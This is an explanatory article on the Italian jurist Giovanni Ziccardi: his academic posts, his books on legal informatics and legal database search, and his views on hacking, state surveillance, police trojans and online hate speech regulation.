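# Giovanni Ziccardi: his career, books and views on digital rights and AI regulation

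## Who is Giovanni Ziccardi, and what posts has he held?

Giovanni Ziccardi (born 1969) is an Italian jurist who works on the law of computers, networks and data. He is full professor of philosophy of law at the University of Milan, where his subject is legal informatics. In 2017 he founded the university's Information Society Law Center (ISLC), a research centre on law and technology, which he directs. He is also a lawyer and a registered journalist. According to the University of Milan's *Department of Legal Sciences & Members*, he sits on the board of Centrico, a technology company in the Sella banking group. He began in the 1990s with work on computer crime and internet security, and his research now covers hacking, surveillance, online hate, the data people leave behind when they die, and artificial intelligence. He writes textbooks for lawyers, books for general readers and occasional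 thrillers about hackers.

### What legal informatics is

Legal informatics (*informatica giuridica*) studies both the use of computing in legal work and the legal questions that computing raises. Ziccardi describes these two halves in the first chapter of a handbook he co-edited, *Smart Cities, Artificial Intelligence and Digital Transformation Law* (Akin, Klimbacher and Ziccardi 2024). The first, legal informatics in the strict sense, covers lawyers' tools, such as legal databases, document management, digital signatures and electronic court proceedings. The second is cyberlaw, or ICT law, which governs computers, networks and data. Ziccardi connects the field to legal philosophy by arguing that the internet raised new versions of questions that legal philosophers already worked on, among them the limits of free expression, the choice between anarchy and regulation in cyberspace, and the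 ethics of using computers. Italian universities also classify professors by national disciplinary sector, and legal informatics shares its sector with philosophy of law (code IUS/20 in older documents, GIUR-17/A in recent ones). Ziccardi's title is therefore not unusual. Giovanni Sartor, who teaches legal computer science and coding for lawyers at Bologna, is listed under philosophy of law on the University of Bologna's *Giovanni Sartor* page. Gometz holds a chair of philosophy of law at Cagliari, where he has taught legal informatics since 2005 (Gometz 2025). The University of Milan has a course called *Philosophy of Law and Legal Information Technology*, whose students read Hans Kelsen's lectures on justice in full.

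Scholars dispute whether cyberlaw is a discipline with its own object and method or a collection of rules that happen to concern computers, because its rules come from criminal, tax, private and public law, and specialists in those branches usually do the teaching and research. Ziccardi describes the dispute in the handbook but does not resolve it. He is more definite about legal informatics in the strict sense, which he regards as a subject for jurists rather than engineers. In his view, it requires some computer science, but not the ability to design an operating system. For that point he relies on Mario Jori, a legal philosopher who edited a textbook of legal informatics in 2006.

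### From Modena to a chair in Milan

Ziccardi comes from Castelfranco Emilia, in the province of Modena. He was given his first computer in 1984 and, according to his own University of Milan page, kept in touch with hacker circles in Italy and abroad from then on. He studied law rather than computer science, graduating from Modena in July 1993.

Ziccardi (2018) records in his *Curriculum Vitae* that he joined the Order of Journalists of Emilia-Romagna in July 1996 and has been a lawyer since January 1997. He joined the Order as a *pubblicista*, the Italian category for people who write for the press alongside another occupation. As a lawyer, he is on the Modena bar's special list for full-time university professors. In May 1998 he founded Net Jus, a web portal on the legal side of the internet, and from November 2000 to December 2001 he ran his own law firm. He also arbitrated domain name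 disputes for eResolution, a Canadian consortium. He wrote a column on digital rights for the weekly *Donna Moderna* for years, and he contributes to newspapers including *Corriere della Sera* and *il Fatto Quotidiano*.

Ziccardi received his doctorate in legal informatics and computer law from Bologna on 5 May 2000, with a thesis on internet security and the legal aspects of computer crime. His tutors were Filippo Sgubbi and Giusella Finocchiaro, and Enrico Pattaro coordinated the programme. According to a biography published by IP Justice, a San Francisco association whose board he later joined, he spent seven years under Pattaro's supervision at CIRFID, a Bologna research centre. Its full name included the history, philosophy and sociology of law as well as "Computer Science and Law", so he learned the subject alongside philosophers from the start. He worked there on civil rights online,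 computer crime, information security, free software, cryptography and digital forensics, which is the collection and analysis of data from devices and networks for use as evidence. Most of his publications since then have developed from these subjects, with online hate and AI as the major later additions.

In May 2001 he took up a research post at Modena, again in the philosophy of law sector, to study the relation between the internet and fundamental rights. In 2002 he moved to Milan, where he taught legal informatics on contract from March to September. The university dates his time as a professor of law from that year. He taught at its postgraduate school for the legal professions from 2003 to 2013. He also taught science students, with a course on information law for students of digital communication in 2008–09 and one on the protection of sensitive data at the Crema campus in 2010–11.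 He joined two national research projects whose Milan unit Jori led. The first, from 2003, concerned the "electronic citizen" and the right to a digital identity, and the second, from 2007, dealt with ethics and the professional duties of lawyers.

From 1 June to 15 July 2013, Ziccardi was a visiting researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law in Freiburg, Germany, where Ulrich Sieber supervised him. At the end of his stay he gave a lecture on the victims of hate speech, and three years later he published a book on online hatred.

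On 14 November 2017 Ziccardi obtained the national qualification for a full chair in philosophy of law, which Italian academics need to compete for such a chair but which does not come with a job. In January 2018 he was still a confirmed associate professor of legal informatics. The university opened a selection for one chair of philosophy of law in his department on 29 November 2023 and declared him the winner by a rector's decree of 12 March 2024 (University of Milan, 2024). He evidently took up the chair within a few months, since he signs as full professor in the smart cities handbook, whose editors dated their introduction August 2024.

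From 2019 Ziccardi was also a Jean Monnet professor, a teaching post with European Union funding, in EU data protection, data governance and cybersecurity. Sources differ on when the post ended. His department gives 2022, while the Information Society Law Center's *Giovanni Ziccardi* page gives 2023. The center's list of research projects dates the chair 2019–2022 but adds that it is "set to close in 2023". These dates suggest that the planned term probably ended in 2022 and the work continued into the following year.

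### The Information Society Law Center

Ziccardi has led the Information Society Law Center (ISLC) since September 2017, and its *Contacts* page, which looks ahead to 2026, still lists him as coordinator. The centre belongs to the university's Cesare Beccaria Department of Legal Sciences and keeps no accounts of its own. It is closer to a network with a small core than to a separate institute. Pierluigi Perri is vice-coordinator and Simone Bonavita is executive director, according to the centre's *About Us* page, and the scholars involved work in fields ranging from legal informatics and criminal procedure to bioethics and ecclesiastical law. Kowalicka (2025), in *Internet Law and Digital Society*, puts the wider network at more than a hundred scholars and professionals around the world.

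As at most academic centres, members of the Information Society Law Center seek research funding, build links with similar centres abroad, publish, and hold an annual conference. At this Digital Transformation Law Conference, they review the past year's research and choose directions for the next. The Center's research subjects are more distinctive, and their range has widened. An early description listed four areas: information warfare and cybersecurity, hate and violence online, cyberbullying, and data protection. In the 2024 handbook, Ziccardi lists eight: broader versions of the original four, plus the European Union's digital policy, the "hybrid jurist" with technical skills, smart cities, and digital products together with the freedom of information. AI has no area of its own but appears in several of the others, as a tool for fraud under computer crime, an ethical problem under politics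 and hate, and an object of regulation under EU policy.

The EU-funded projects give a better idea of the daily work. RELATION (2022–2024) covered research and education against antisemitism, and its partners included the Italian foundation that runs the Contemporary Jewish Documentation Centre. SMIDGE (2023–2026), whose partners include the University of Copenhagen and De Montfort University, studies extremist narratives on social media among middle-aged people, who are easy to overlook because the debate mostly concerns the young. PAIDEIA, which began in 2023, prepares teachers for AI in education. The Jean Monnet professorship had its own project, DATAGOV, for which the Information Society Law Center planned an undergraduate course on data governance and cybersecurity in two 48-hour parts, plus a shorter, free online version open to anyone.

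The most accessible output is a book series, "Information, Law & Society", published open access by Milano University Press. Its first volume is a handbook on smart cities and AI that Ziccardi edited with Eylül Erva Akin and Simona Klimbacher. The book grew out of a course of the same name, taught in English for more than ten years, which had about 100 students in the year before publication, most of them from abroad. The teaching team wanted a single text to replace the list of open-access papers that students had used to prepare for the exam. The handbook has eighteen chapters in three parts, on the law of digital transformation, on AI, and on smart cities and digital society. Ziccardi wrote the introductions to the first two parts. Other chapters compare the European, American and Chinese approaches or cover subjects such as copyright in AI output and crime on the dark web. Akin and colleagues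 left out detailed accounts of statutes because these change too quickly, especially in the EU, so the handbook is a good introduction to the field but a poor reference for what a given regulation requires.

The second volume, edited by Paulina Kowalicka, is a collection of 24 specialised chapters rather than a textbook. Their subjects include sharing information about cyberattacks under EU law, crimes in virtual worlds, digital inheritance in Brazil and facial recognition. The book also shows how hard it is for legal publishing to keep up with new laws. It came out in 2025, but one chapter discusses the "proposal" for the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which had been in force since 1 August 2024.

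### The journal, the book series and the courses

Ziccardi has directed the journal *Ciberspazio e Diritto* ("Cyberspace and Law"), published by Mucchi in Modena, since January 2000, a few months before he received his doctorate. The university still describes him as its director on a page that links to his 2023 CVs. In 1999 he took charge of a Mucchi book series called "Virtuality". In 2014 he and Perri began directing a second series, "Informatica Giuridica", at Giuffrè, a legal publisher in Milan that has also published many of his textbooks. He was directing both series in January 2018.

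His current teaching at Milan includes the smart cities course and another on the law of digital products. He founded and directs two courses for graduates, one on computer crimes and digital investigations and the other on legal technology, smart contracts (agreements that software carries out automatically) and coding for lawyers. He set up the university's Master in Cybersecurity with Danilo Bruschi and Maddalena Sorrentino, and he teaches the computer crimes module in a master's programme in legal informatics at Bologna. Some earlier courses have closed or been taken over by others. Ziccardi mentions one on computer forensics and digital investigations that ran for seven editions.

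He has also taught people outside the legal profession. In 2005 he taught computer forensics to officers at the Genoa training centre of the postal police, the branch of the Italian state police that handles crime on communication networks. In 2009 he organised a 60-hour course for prison service staff in Lombardy on digital forensics and how to check the computers that inmates use. He has also trained court staff, hospital employees and provincial officials in privacy and security.

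### Roles outside the university

Several of Ziccardi's outside roles relate directly to his writing, though not all are current. In 2013 he sat on the ethics board of VOX-Pol, an EU-funded research network on online extremism and political hate speech; his CV lists only that year. In January 2018 he listed a current post on the board of IP Justice, which campaigns on intellectual property and civil liberties. IP Justice's own biography of him is older, since it credits him with five books, whereas by 2018 he counted nineteen monographs in Italian alone. His department's recent account of him omits the IP Justice role, and without newer evidence it is safer to treat it as a past one. The department also describes him as a former member of the university's ethics and data protection committees.

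In 2007 Ziccardi took part in a research project with Microsoft Italia on interoperability, the ability of different systems to work together. In 2014 he took part in another, with Giuffrè, on how users search legal databases and on new predictive techniques for those databases. At the beginning of 2018 he was on the scientific committee of the Italian chapter of the Cloud Security Alliance and on the arbitration panel of CLUSIT, the Italian association for information security.

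The seat at Centrico is more recent than any of these. It is not in Ziccardi's 2018 CV. The University of Milan lists it as a current post in a biography that calls him full professor and so dates from 2024 or later. The university describes Centrico as a financial technology, cybersecurity and AI company. Ziccardi's 2024 handbook discusses EU rules on these subjects, including the AI Act and DORA, the regulation on the digital resilience of banks and other financial firms. He therefore has a commercial connection to a sector whose regulation he studies.

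## What does he think lawyers need to know about computers?

Since at least 2005, Ziccardi has wanted lawyers to control the computers they work on by setting them up properly, protecting the data on them and searching legal sources competently. His early manuals already covered privacy, security and digital evidence. By 2025 he also wanted lawyers to know about programming, risk analysis and AI, and to understand cloud contracts.

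### The manuals of 2005 to 2008

Giuffrè published three of Ziccardi's manuals between 2005 and 2008. *Telematica giuridica* (2005) covers the advanced use of new technologies by legal professionals in more than 560 pages. A 450-page "short manual" followed in 2006. The 2008 manual has two volumes. According to the full titles in Ziccardi's 2018 curriculum, the first covers counterculture, legal informatics, and the freedom of software and knowledge, and the second covers privacy, computer security, computer forensics and digital investigations.

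The lawyers' manual begins, oddly, with counterculture, and an article from the same year, *Controcultura, cybercultura e diritto* (Ziccardi 2008), helps to explain why. It covers the "independence" of cyberspace, free access to culture, source code and knowledge, and the sharing of goods in digital markets. These began as the causes of programmers and activists, but they are also legal problems, since a dispute over who may copy or modify a program is a dispute about copyright and licences.

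The second volume was closer to daily practice. A defence lawyer cannot easily challenge the way the police copied a hard disk without knowing how they did it. Ziccardi wrote a book on criminal investigation and computing with Luca Luparia in 2007. In *Informatica, comportamenti e diritto* (2008), he examined best practices and codes of ethics for forensic work under Italian procedural law.

### The lawyer as hacker

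In his writing for lawyers, Ziccardi uses "hacker" to mean someone with a practical approach to computers, not an intruder. Ziccardi (2005), in *Il giurista hacker e il corretto approccio alle tecnologie informatiche* ("The hacker jurist and the correct approach to computer technologies"), compared different ways of using computers in legal practice. According to the abstract, his subjects ranged from technical data protection to the "perfect" setup of a personal computer. The hacker lawyer therefore tries to understand and configure the computer instead of accepting it as the shop or the office technician delivered it. Ziccardi used the word again in the title of *L'avvocato hacker* ("The Hacker Lawyer"), a book missing from the list of monographs in his 2018 curriculum. He also writes about hacking as political dissent, but a lawyer can adopt these working habits without sharing the politics.

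*Tecnologia e diritto* is a 2017 textbook that Ziccardi edited with Pierluigi Perri, with more than thirty contributors. Carbone (2017), in a review, reports from the preface that the editors wanted to give solid foundations to jurists who do not know technology, and to those who believe they know it but have not mastered it. The second group is probably harder to teach, since someone who has used email and a word processor for twenty years has little reason to feel ignorant. Carbone recalls that until the early 2000s most jurists used computers as a replacement for the typewriter and the post. He thinks digital illiteracy is still widespread, although law faculties now have permanent chairs of legal informatics. His review is warm throughout, and he does not test any of the book's advice.

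Ziccardi gives more concrete advice in a later guide, written with Perri and colleagues, for professionals who suddenly had to work from home. His contributions to its 28 short chapters include an introduction to encryption and a chapter on keeping data in more than one place, which he calls a daily "philosophy". In another, he recommends virtual machines, simulated computers that run inside a real one, because a dangerous file opened there is less likely to damage the rest of the computer. He also wrote the chapters on securing a phone that holds a whole professional office and on human behaviour as a weak point. Most of this advice would suit an accountant or a doctor equally well. The duty of professional secrecy, which Perri discusses near the start of the guide, is particular to lawyers.

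### *Legal Informatics* (2025)

Ziccardi's fullest account of the subject in English is *Legal Informatics* (Edward Elgar, 2025), which has seven chapters in three parts. The bookseller's page, Wildy's *Legal Informatics*, recommends it to scholars and to lawyers and judges who want to improve their digital literacy. The space he gives each subject roughly indicates his priorities. Cybersecurity has the longest chapter, at 65 pages, while legal design, legal technology and coding share 25 pages and professional secrecy has 14.

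In the opening chapter, *The fundamental role of legal informatics in the digital society* (2025), Ziccardi presents legal informatics as a discipline connecting law and technology that can make legal work more efficient and widen access to justice. He reviews the division between legal informatics and ICT law, the effect of databases such as LexisNexis and Westlaw, and the electronic filing of court documents. He also considers what the "sensor society", in which everyday devices constantly collect data, means for data protection. According to the abstract, he concludes with education and lawyers' need for digital literacy.

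A law firm that uses cloud computing, meaning storage and software on someone else's servers, may not know which country its clients' files are in or whose courts could order their disclosure. Ziccardi (2025) discusses these problems of security and jurisdiction in *The jurist and the cloud and big data ecosystem*, together with predictive analytics, the use of large data sets to estimate what will happen. He thinks big data makes a kind of legal foresight possible but also raises serious ethical and regulatory problems. The chapter continues the 2008 manual's interest in free knowledge by covering open data, with Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, and the activist Aaron Swartz among its main figures.

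*The jurist and cybersecurity* (2025) follows a chapter on computer ethics and AI. Lawyers are attractive targets for cyberattacks because they hold other people's secrets, so Ziccardi wants them to recognise phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files) and ransomware (programs that lock data until the victim pays). He also expects them to know the main European rules: the GDPR on personal data, DORA for financial firms, and the NIS 2 directive on the security of important services. The chapter also covers impact assessments. In a data protection impact assessment, an organisation describes what it plans to do with personal data, identifies the risks to the people concerned and decides how to reduce them. A fundamental rights impact assessment applies similar reasoning to a wider set of rights. Lawyers who advise on these assessments, or who serve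 as data protection officers, need security knowledge for their clients as well as for their own firms. Ziccardi draws on the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the LPLC, an Australian insurer of lawyers, for practical guidance.

The third part of the book concerns newer skills. Legal design applies designers' methods to legal documents and services, so that a tenant, for example, can find in a lease what to do when the heating fails. In *Legal design, legal tech and coding for lawyers* (2025), Ziccardi relies mainly on the scholar Margaret Hagan for this subject. He then reviews two courses, "Coding for Lawyers" at King's College and Harvard's "CS50 for Lawyers", and the growing use of the programming language Python to analyse legal data. He also covers markdown, which uses simple symbols in plain text to mark headings and emphasis. A plain text file will open in almost any program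 and is easy to compare with an earlier version.

Professional secrecy limits what a lawyer may do with these tools. A lawyer who pastes a client's contract into a chatbot may be disclosing it to the company that runs the service. The chapter on professional ethics, *Legal informatics, deontology and the secrecy of the profession* (2025), covers the European Bars Federation's rules on ChatGPT and the International Bar Association's principles on lawyers' conduct on social media. The abstract mentions both but does not give Ziccardi's opinion of them.

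The last chapter, *Documentary and managerial legal informatics* (2025), covers the oldest part of the field: electronic documents, database searches, online court proceedings and the drafting of legal texts. It discusses Akoma Ntoso, a standard for marking up laws and judgments. The markup labels each part of a text, such as an article, a date or a reference to another law, so that software can process it. A program can then find every provision that cites a repealed article, which is slow and unreliable work for a person.

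Ziccardi explains in the two-page *Conclusions* (2025) why he thinks these skills are urgent. Generative AI has begun to change nearly every part of legal practice, including research and contract analysis, while the profession is in crisis and the number of practising lawyers is falling. He calls for a new generation of jurists who know the law but can also program, protect data, analyse risks, work with AI and understand contracts for cloud services. Although technology has greatly changed databases, drafting and the professional use of computers, he still places them at the core of the discipline, so the book extends the programme of the 2000s.

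### How a database shapes what a lawyer finds

Ziccardi has done his most specialised research on searching legal databases, which seems to be the simplest of these skills. In *Le nuove modalità di ricerca nelle banche di dati giuridiche* (Ziccardi 2014), he describes legal information retrieval as a long series of steps. Editors collect laws, judgments and commentary, summarise them, mark up terms or passages so that a computer can recognise them, and catalogue and publish the results before anyone searches them. Each step affects the next, so if an editor's summary of a judgment omits a secondary point, a lawyer who searches only the summaries will not find it. Ziccardi also cites the Israeli scholar Aviezri Fraenkel, who remarked in 1969 that "legal document retrieval" would be a more accurate name. Such a system returned documents, and the lawyer still had to find the law in them.

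DeJure is a large Italian legal database. According to its user guide, in a basic search the user enters words, chooses some or all of the archives, and receives a list of every matching document, grouped by type. When a search like this misses a document in the chosen archives, it is usually because the lawyer chose the wrong words. Ziccardi's article is about databases that also predict the user's questions and order the results to fit what the user seems to want.

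Suppose a lawyer wants judgments on employers who read their staff's email. She types the Italian words for "employee" and "email", but many judges write "worker" and "electronic mail", so a plain search misses their judgments. If the database suggests the other terms, it corrects her mistake. But if the suggestions come from what earlier users typed, they will also lead her towards the usual way of framing the problem and away from a rare argument that might win her case. Prediction has a similar effect. The system may infer from her past searches that she practises employment law, and so move criminal judgments about unlawful access to email so far down the list that she may never reach them.

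Ranking is harder to notice because it makes a search feel better. Researchers in information retrieval measure a search by its precision, the share of the retrieved documents that are relevant, and its recall, the share of all relevant documents that it retrieved. If the database holds 40 relevant judgments and the search returns 50 documents, 20 of them relevant, precision is 40 per cent and recall is 50 per cent. A good ranking might put nine relevant judgments among the first ten results. A lawyer who stops there has seen a list with 90 per cent precision but under 25 per cent recall, because it includes only nine of the 40 relevant judgments. Nine good results are enough for choosing a restaurant, but a lawyer may lose a case because the other side cites a relevant judgment the lawyer hasn't seen.

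Ziccardi set out to study these effects on a working system. The 2014 article ends with a research proposal, and on 19 September that year he presented a paper at the national congress of the Italian Society for Philosophy of Law in Ravenna. Its title calls the work a real experiment on DeJure/IusExplorer and lists search errors, the ranking of results, suggested terms and algorithms that predict what the user wants. Ziccardi's CV gives no sample, procedure or result, so the experiment cannot support any claim about how Italian lawyers search. In 2015 he published a 124-page book on automated legal research, *La ricerca automatizzata dell'informazione giuridica*, which covers search habits, predictive theories and free access to legal information. He followed it in 2016 with a chapter on the language of database searches.

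Giuffrè, his commercial partner in this work, had an interest in the subject because it is the company behind DeJure. It took part in his 2014 research project on legal databases and published the 2015 book. Such a partnership can let a researcher see parts of a commercial system that outsiders rarely see, but it is a weak basis for judging whether that system serves lawyers well.

The 2025 book also covers AI-based search and "legal prompting", the writing of instructions for a generative AI system. Recall is a more serious problem with generated answers because they may not show which judgments the system left out. With a ranked list, the lawyer can at least continue to the second page.

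### Do lawyers really need to code?

Carbone reports that *Tecnologia e diritto*'s editors saw a risk that some of the book's technical content would be obsolete soon after publication. They answered that legal informatics has always had to offer jurists something of immediate practical use as well as theory. They also avoided excessive detail and added reading lists for further study. This is a good defence of teaching principles such as backups and risk analysis, but a weaker one of teaching a particular programming language or product.

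Another objection concerns legal reasoning. *Intelligenza artificiale e professioni legali. La questione del metodo* (2019), which is not a reply to Ziccardi, accepts that the legal professions need AI but warns against adopting it naively. It argues that computer models draw conclusions from given assumptions in a single line of reasoning, whereas legal method is a dialogue in which the parties also contest the assumptions. Lawyers still have reason to learn about computers, because one who understands how a model works is better placed to see what it leaves out. But the argument does count against trusting a database to predict what a lawyer wants, because lawyers often discover the right question only while reading the cases.

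Ziccardi's statements about programming are in tension. In the 2024 handbook he asked jurists for only a limited knowledge of computer science, but in 2025 he put programming first in his list of skills. Both can hold if he means small tasks, such as writing a short Python script that extracts the court, date and outcome from a thousand judgments. He teaches coding to law graduates in Milan. The courses at King's College and Harvard are evidence that law schools see a demand for such teaching, but they don't show that lawyers who can program serve their clients better. The case for security training is stronger, because every lawyer holds confidential data, while only some will need to analyse a thousand judgments.

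## What does he argue about hacking, surveillance and online hate?

In his writing on rights online, Ziccardi defends encryption and anonymity, even though the encryption that protects a client's file, or a dissident from the secret police, can also protect a criminal from the police. He distrusts new criminal offences and thinks online abuse has more to do with how people behave than with the internet. His position has changed most on the large platforms. He still does not want them to judge speech, but he no longer thinks they should be left to regulate themselves.

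### Hackers and dissidents

Ziccardi published *Hacker*, a book in Italian, in 2011, and soon took up the subject in English in *Resistance, Liberation Technology and Human Rights in the Digital Age* (Ziccardi, 2012), which starts from the difference between hacking and computer crime. He treats hacking as a practical skill, as in his advice to lawyers, and computer crime as an act that a statute forbids, such as entering a system without permission or destroying its data. Someone who finds a flaw in a program on her own computer is hacking and has usually broken no law, while a thief who logs in with a stolen password commits a crime without any hacking skill.

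According to the abstract, he then discusses hacktivism (hacking for a political cause), information war between states, open data movements, "Twitter Revolutions" and the hacking of state technologies, with a focus on human rights under oppressive regimes. The distinction is hardest to apply in such countries. A dissident who copies files from a ministry's server to expose state torture commits a crime under that state's law. Local law cannot settle whether she did wrong, so anyone defending her needs a standard above it, and human rights are the obvious candidate.

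In the edition dated 2013, Ziccardi gives a chapter to liberation technology, meaning tools such as encryption and anonymity software when people use them to escape censorship or expose abuses. Tor, the best-known anonymity tool, passes a user's traffic through several computers in turn, so that none of them can identify both the user and the site she is visiting.

Ziccardi does not think a good cause justifies every kind of hacking. In *Le espressioni d'odio sulle piattaforme digitali* ("Expressions of hate on digital platforms"), Ziccardi (2021) objects that hacker groups trying to "clean" the web of hateful material decide for themselves what to remove, and that they may suppress lawful speech or get in the way of investigators.

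### Surveillance by states and companies

Ziccardi's main book on surveillance is *Internet, controllo e libertà* (2015), published less than two years after Edward Snowden revealed the mass surveillance programmes of the American and British governments. In a long review, *Prigionieri nella rete?* ("Prisoners in the net?"), Campanelli (2015) reports that Ziccardi sees surveillance, control, secrecy and transparency as the four basic elements of the information society, and that they now affect the "electronic body" as well as the physical one. The phrase comes from the jurist Stefano Rodotà, who used it for all the information databases hold about a person.

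The book's most interesting legal point, which Ziccardi takes from the American scholar Yochai Benkler, is that a government can get the effect of censorship without having to defend it in court if it can persuade private companies to stop serving a speaker. Constitutions limit what a state may do to a speaker, but they mostly do not bind a company that enforces its terms of service. In December 2010 the United States government had no easy legal way to shut down WikiLeaks, which was publishing its diplomatic cables. Technology companies could stop serving the site, however, and Amazon, which had been hosting it, did.

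Ziccardi also holds users partly responsible. Digital systems record by default, since engineers designed them "to track, and not to forget", and most people share personal information freely because they do not think anonymity is worth defending. Better technology and laws will therefore achieve little unless habits change too.

Campanelli finds this convincing but has several objections. He thinks the book adds nothing substantial to the known facts and is valuable for the legal framework it gives them. The four elements seem to him a convenient way to organise chapters, since Ziccardi does not argue for them in detail. He also places the book in a liberal tradition that worries about privacy and personal data and pays less attention to net neutrality, unequal access and the right of small radical minorities to organise online. The last complaint is fair to the 2015 book but less so to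 Ziccardi's work as a whole, because much of the English book concerns dissent. Campanelli's most unsettling suggestion is that people may adapt. If everyone's past is permanently on record, they may learn to ignore it, and younger people may care more about social isolation than about privacy. That would weaken an appeal to users' awareness, because they could understand the risks and still not mind.

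### When the police hack a suspect's device

A traditional wiretap copies a conversation in transit, usually with the phone company's help, without altering the suspect's phone. A police trojan, which Italian lawyers call a *captatore informatico*, is software that investigators secretly install on the device. It can read messages before the device encrypts them, copy files, record the screen and switch on the microphone. In the P4 inquiry, an Italian investigation of the early 2010s, investigators used one to turn a suspect's computer into a listening device.

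Sicurezza e Giustizia (2017), an Italian journal on security and justice, published two criticisms that show why the wiretap is a poor model for police trojans. First, a trojan alters the computer it enters, which seems to conflict with a 2008 law on digital evidence. A defence lawyer can reasonably ask how anyone knows that a file was there before the trojan was installed. Second, a trojan records behaviour that is not communication, such as writing a diary entry that is never sent. The journal suggested restricting trojans for the time being, for example to mafia cases and others in which the law already lets police delay a seizure.

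The Italian rules under discussion that year were less restrictive. The lawyer Gallus (2017) lists the main conditions. A judge's order must explain why the investigation needs this method, and the microphone may start only on a specific remote command, so that installing the software does not begin a continuous recording. For most crimes, police may listen inside a home only if the criminal activity is happening there. That limit does not apply to the most serious organised crime and terrorism cases, in which a prosecutor may also authorise urgent use of the trojan.

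Ziccardi himself published two articles in 2017 about the European Parliament's work on the subject, *Parlamento Europeo, captatore informatico e attività di hacking delle Forze dell'Ordine* and *Lo studio del Parlamento Europeo sull'attività di hacking delle Forze dell'Ordine*. The second deals with legislative policy as well as law. He did not propose the safeguards above, but they fit a principle he later stated about online hate, that states should not legislate in an emergency at the expense of fundamental guarantees.

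### Is the internet to blame for hatred?

In September 2016 Italian newspapers and television were blaming the internet for a series of deaths and humiliations. Ziccardi (2016), in *Non è la rete ad essere cattiva* ("It isn't the net that is bad"), replied that they were missing the real problem. When a twelve-year-old attacks a disabled child and films it, he wrote, the public argues about the YouTube video and the need for new rules, although the problem is the bully's upbringing. He saw two motives for blaming the internet. It spares parents, journalists and politicians a harder discussion, and it gives people who dislike a free network an excuse to control it.

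He added that the internet had long since stopped being a legal Wild West and that Italy now had too many rules for it, most of them bad. He opposed new offences and heavier penalties for existing ones committed online. He also criticised a cyberbullying bill, then close to approval, as full of provisions hostile to freedom.

For the disabled child, however, the video may be the worse injury, because it stays online after the attack ends. Ziccardi accepts that the internet spreads and preserves harm as nothing did before. He concludes that people should be more careful online, which is sensible advice for someone about to post something but doesn't help a victim filmed by someone else.

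By 2021 Ziccardi had a fuller account of how online hate differs from the older kind. It spreads further and lasts longer, and people write more violently from behind a screen, often with a false sense of anonymity. They can use new forms, such as doctored photographs, and find allies without ever meeting them. Many also treat the internet as a stage. He still insists that the internet is a neutral tool, because it spreads corrections and replies to hatred just as well. He warns that if politicians stop believing this, they will punish online speech more harshly, restrict anonymity and ban encryption. He may be right, but the bad consequences of believing that the internet is harmful don't show that the belief is false.

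His later work makes the claim of neutrality harder to defend. In a chapter of the collection *Parole pericolose in rete* ("Dangerous words online"), he discusses a report by an Italian government working group on online hate, which found that algorithms and interfaces influence what people see and share. Ziccardi considers it beyond doubt that a platform built around advertising, where any reaction has a price, may tend to accept more hateful messages. The two views are compatible if neutrality applies only to the underlying network and not to the platforms. But in 2016 he defended "the net and social media" together, so he seems to have changed his mind about platforms.

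Ziccardi has consistently argued that politicians spread online hate. In May 2016, in *L'odio crea consenso* ("Hate creates consensus"), he described them as both victims and sources of it. Five years later he said that perhaps the most important point of all was that people who should set an example had become habitual, "institutional" carriers of hatred. He argues that they use it to win votes, while news sites use it to attract clicks. In the years between, he published two books on politics online, *Tecnologie per il potere* (2019) and, in English, *Online Political Hate Speech in Europe* (2020). According to its publisher, *Online Political Hate Speech in Europe* examines legal and technological remedies and the prospects for a unified European framework.

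### Where free speech ends

Whether people have a right to hate is one of the questions in *L'odio online* (2016), according to the description of the book by the Accademia di Belle Arti di Bari. Ziccardi's clearest legal answer came two years later. Ziccardi (2018), in *Il contrasto dell'odio online* ("Countering online hate"), starts from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that requires states to prohibit national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. From this and other texts he concludes that almost every interpretation of hate speech has at least three requirements:

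- The speaker clearly intends to incite hatred.
- The speaker actually incites it, in a way that could cause acts of hatred or violence against the targets.
- The violence or discrimination happens, or is about to happen.

A man who urges an angry crowd to burn down the mosque across the street meets all three criteria, even if the police arrive in time to stop the attack. The definition excludes even the crudest statement if its author does not mean to incite others, so a man who posts that Muslims disgust him probably meets none of them.

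But Ziccardi is not entirely comfortable with such a narrow test. In the same article he praises a 1997 Council of Europe recommendation as more modern, although it also covers speech that merely justifies racial hatred. In 2021 he went further, saying that the American "clear and present danger" test, which lets a state stop speech only if it creates an immediate and concrete threat, seemed to be losing its usefulness online. He now saw the main risk in hatred that becomes part of daily life and slowly wears away the social fabric without inciting anyone to violence. Some of this is what English-speaking writers call "cool hate", which works through sarcasm and ridicule rather than open rage.

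A law that requires imminent harm will miss the worst harm if that harm is slow. Ziccardi does not conclude from this that states should punish more speech. In 2018 he called law a dangerous tool when speech borders on opinion, because it can become an instrument of censorship and even of hate. In 2021 he recommended education, counter-speech (replies to hateful posts), clearer platform rules and software that detects violent language. He would apparently reserve punishment for something close to incitement.

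He points out several weaknesses in those other means. Calm people tend to avoid heated arguments, so the users best able to answer hatred often stay silent. Education has to start very early, because Italian children were getting smartphones at about age eight, according to national statistics he cites. He also cites the scholar Raphael Cohen-Almagor's view that answering speech with more speech may not be enough against organised propaganda, and that standards of social responsibility are also needed.

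### What he asks of platforms

In 2021 Ziccardi did not want internet companies to become the "sheriff" of the network. A duty to check everything before publication would cost so much that most companies would have to leave the market, and software is bad at interpreting tone and context in a short message. He thought automated tools could help to find pockets of hatred, but he feared a "dictatorship of the algorithm" if computers decided what to censor. Programs can more easily detect an attack by its volume, such as when one person suddenly receives hundreds of messages from the same group of accounts, because this doesn't require interpreting the messages.

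Germany took a tougher approach with a law that came fully into effect in 2018 and put heavy pressure on the large social networks to remove illegal content. In *Parole pericolose in rete*, Ziccardi writes that this tempts employees to delete doubtful posts. They have a few hours to decide, and they know that leaving an illegal post up could cost the company millions, while deleting a lawful one costs it almost nothing. He also notes that judging political or religious hatred can require historical knowledge that moderators may lack.

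Yet he concludes in the same chapter that self-regulation has clearly failed and that rules shared between states and platforms had become inevitable. Anrò gives figures elsewhere in the book that partly support him. In 2016 Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Microsoft signed a voluntary European code, agreeing to review reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. Signatories met that deadline for 90.4 per cent of reports in 2020, 81 per cent in 2021 and 64.4 per cent in 2022. The removal rate was about 63 per cent in both 2021 and 2022, but it is a less useful measure because some reported posts may have been lawful.

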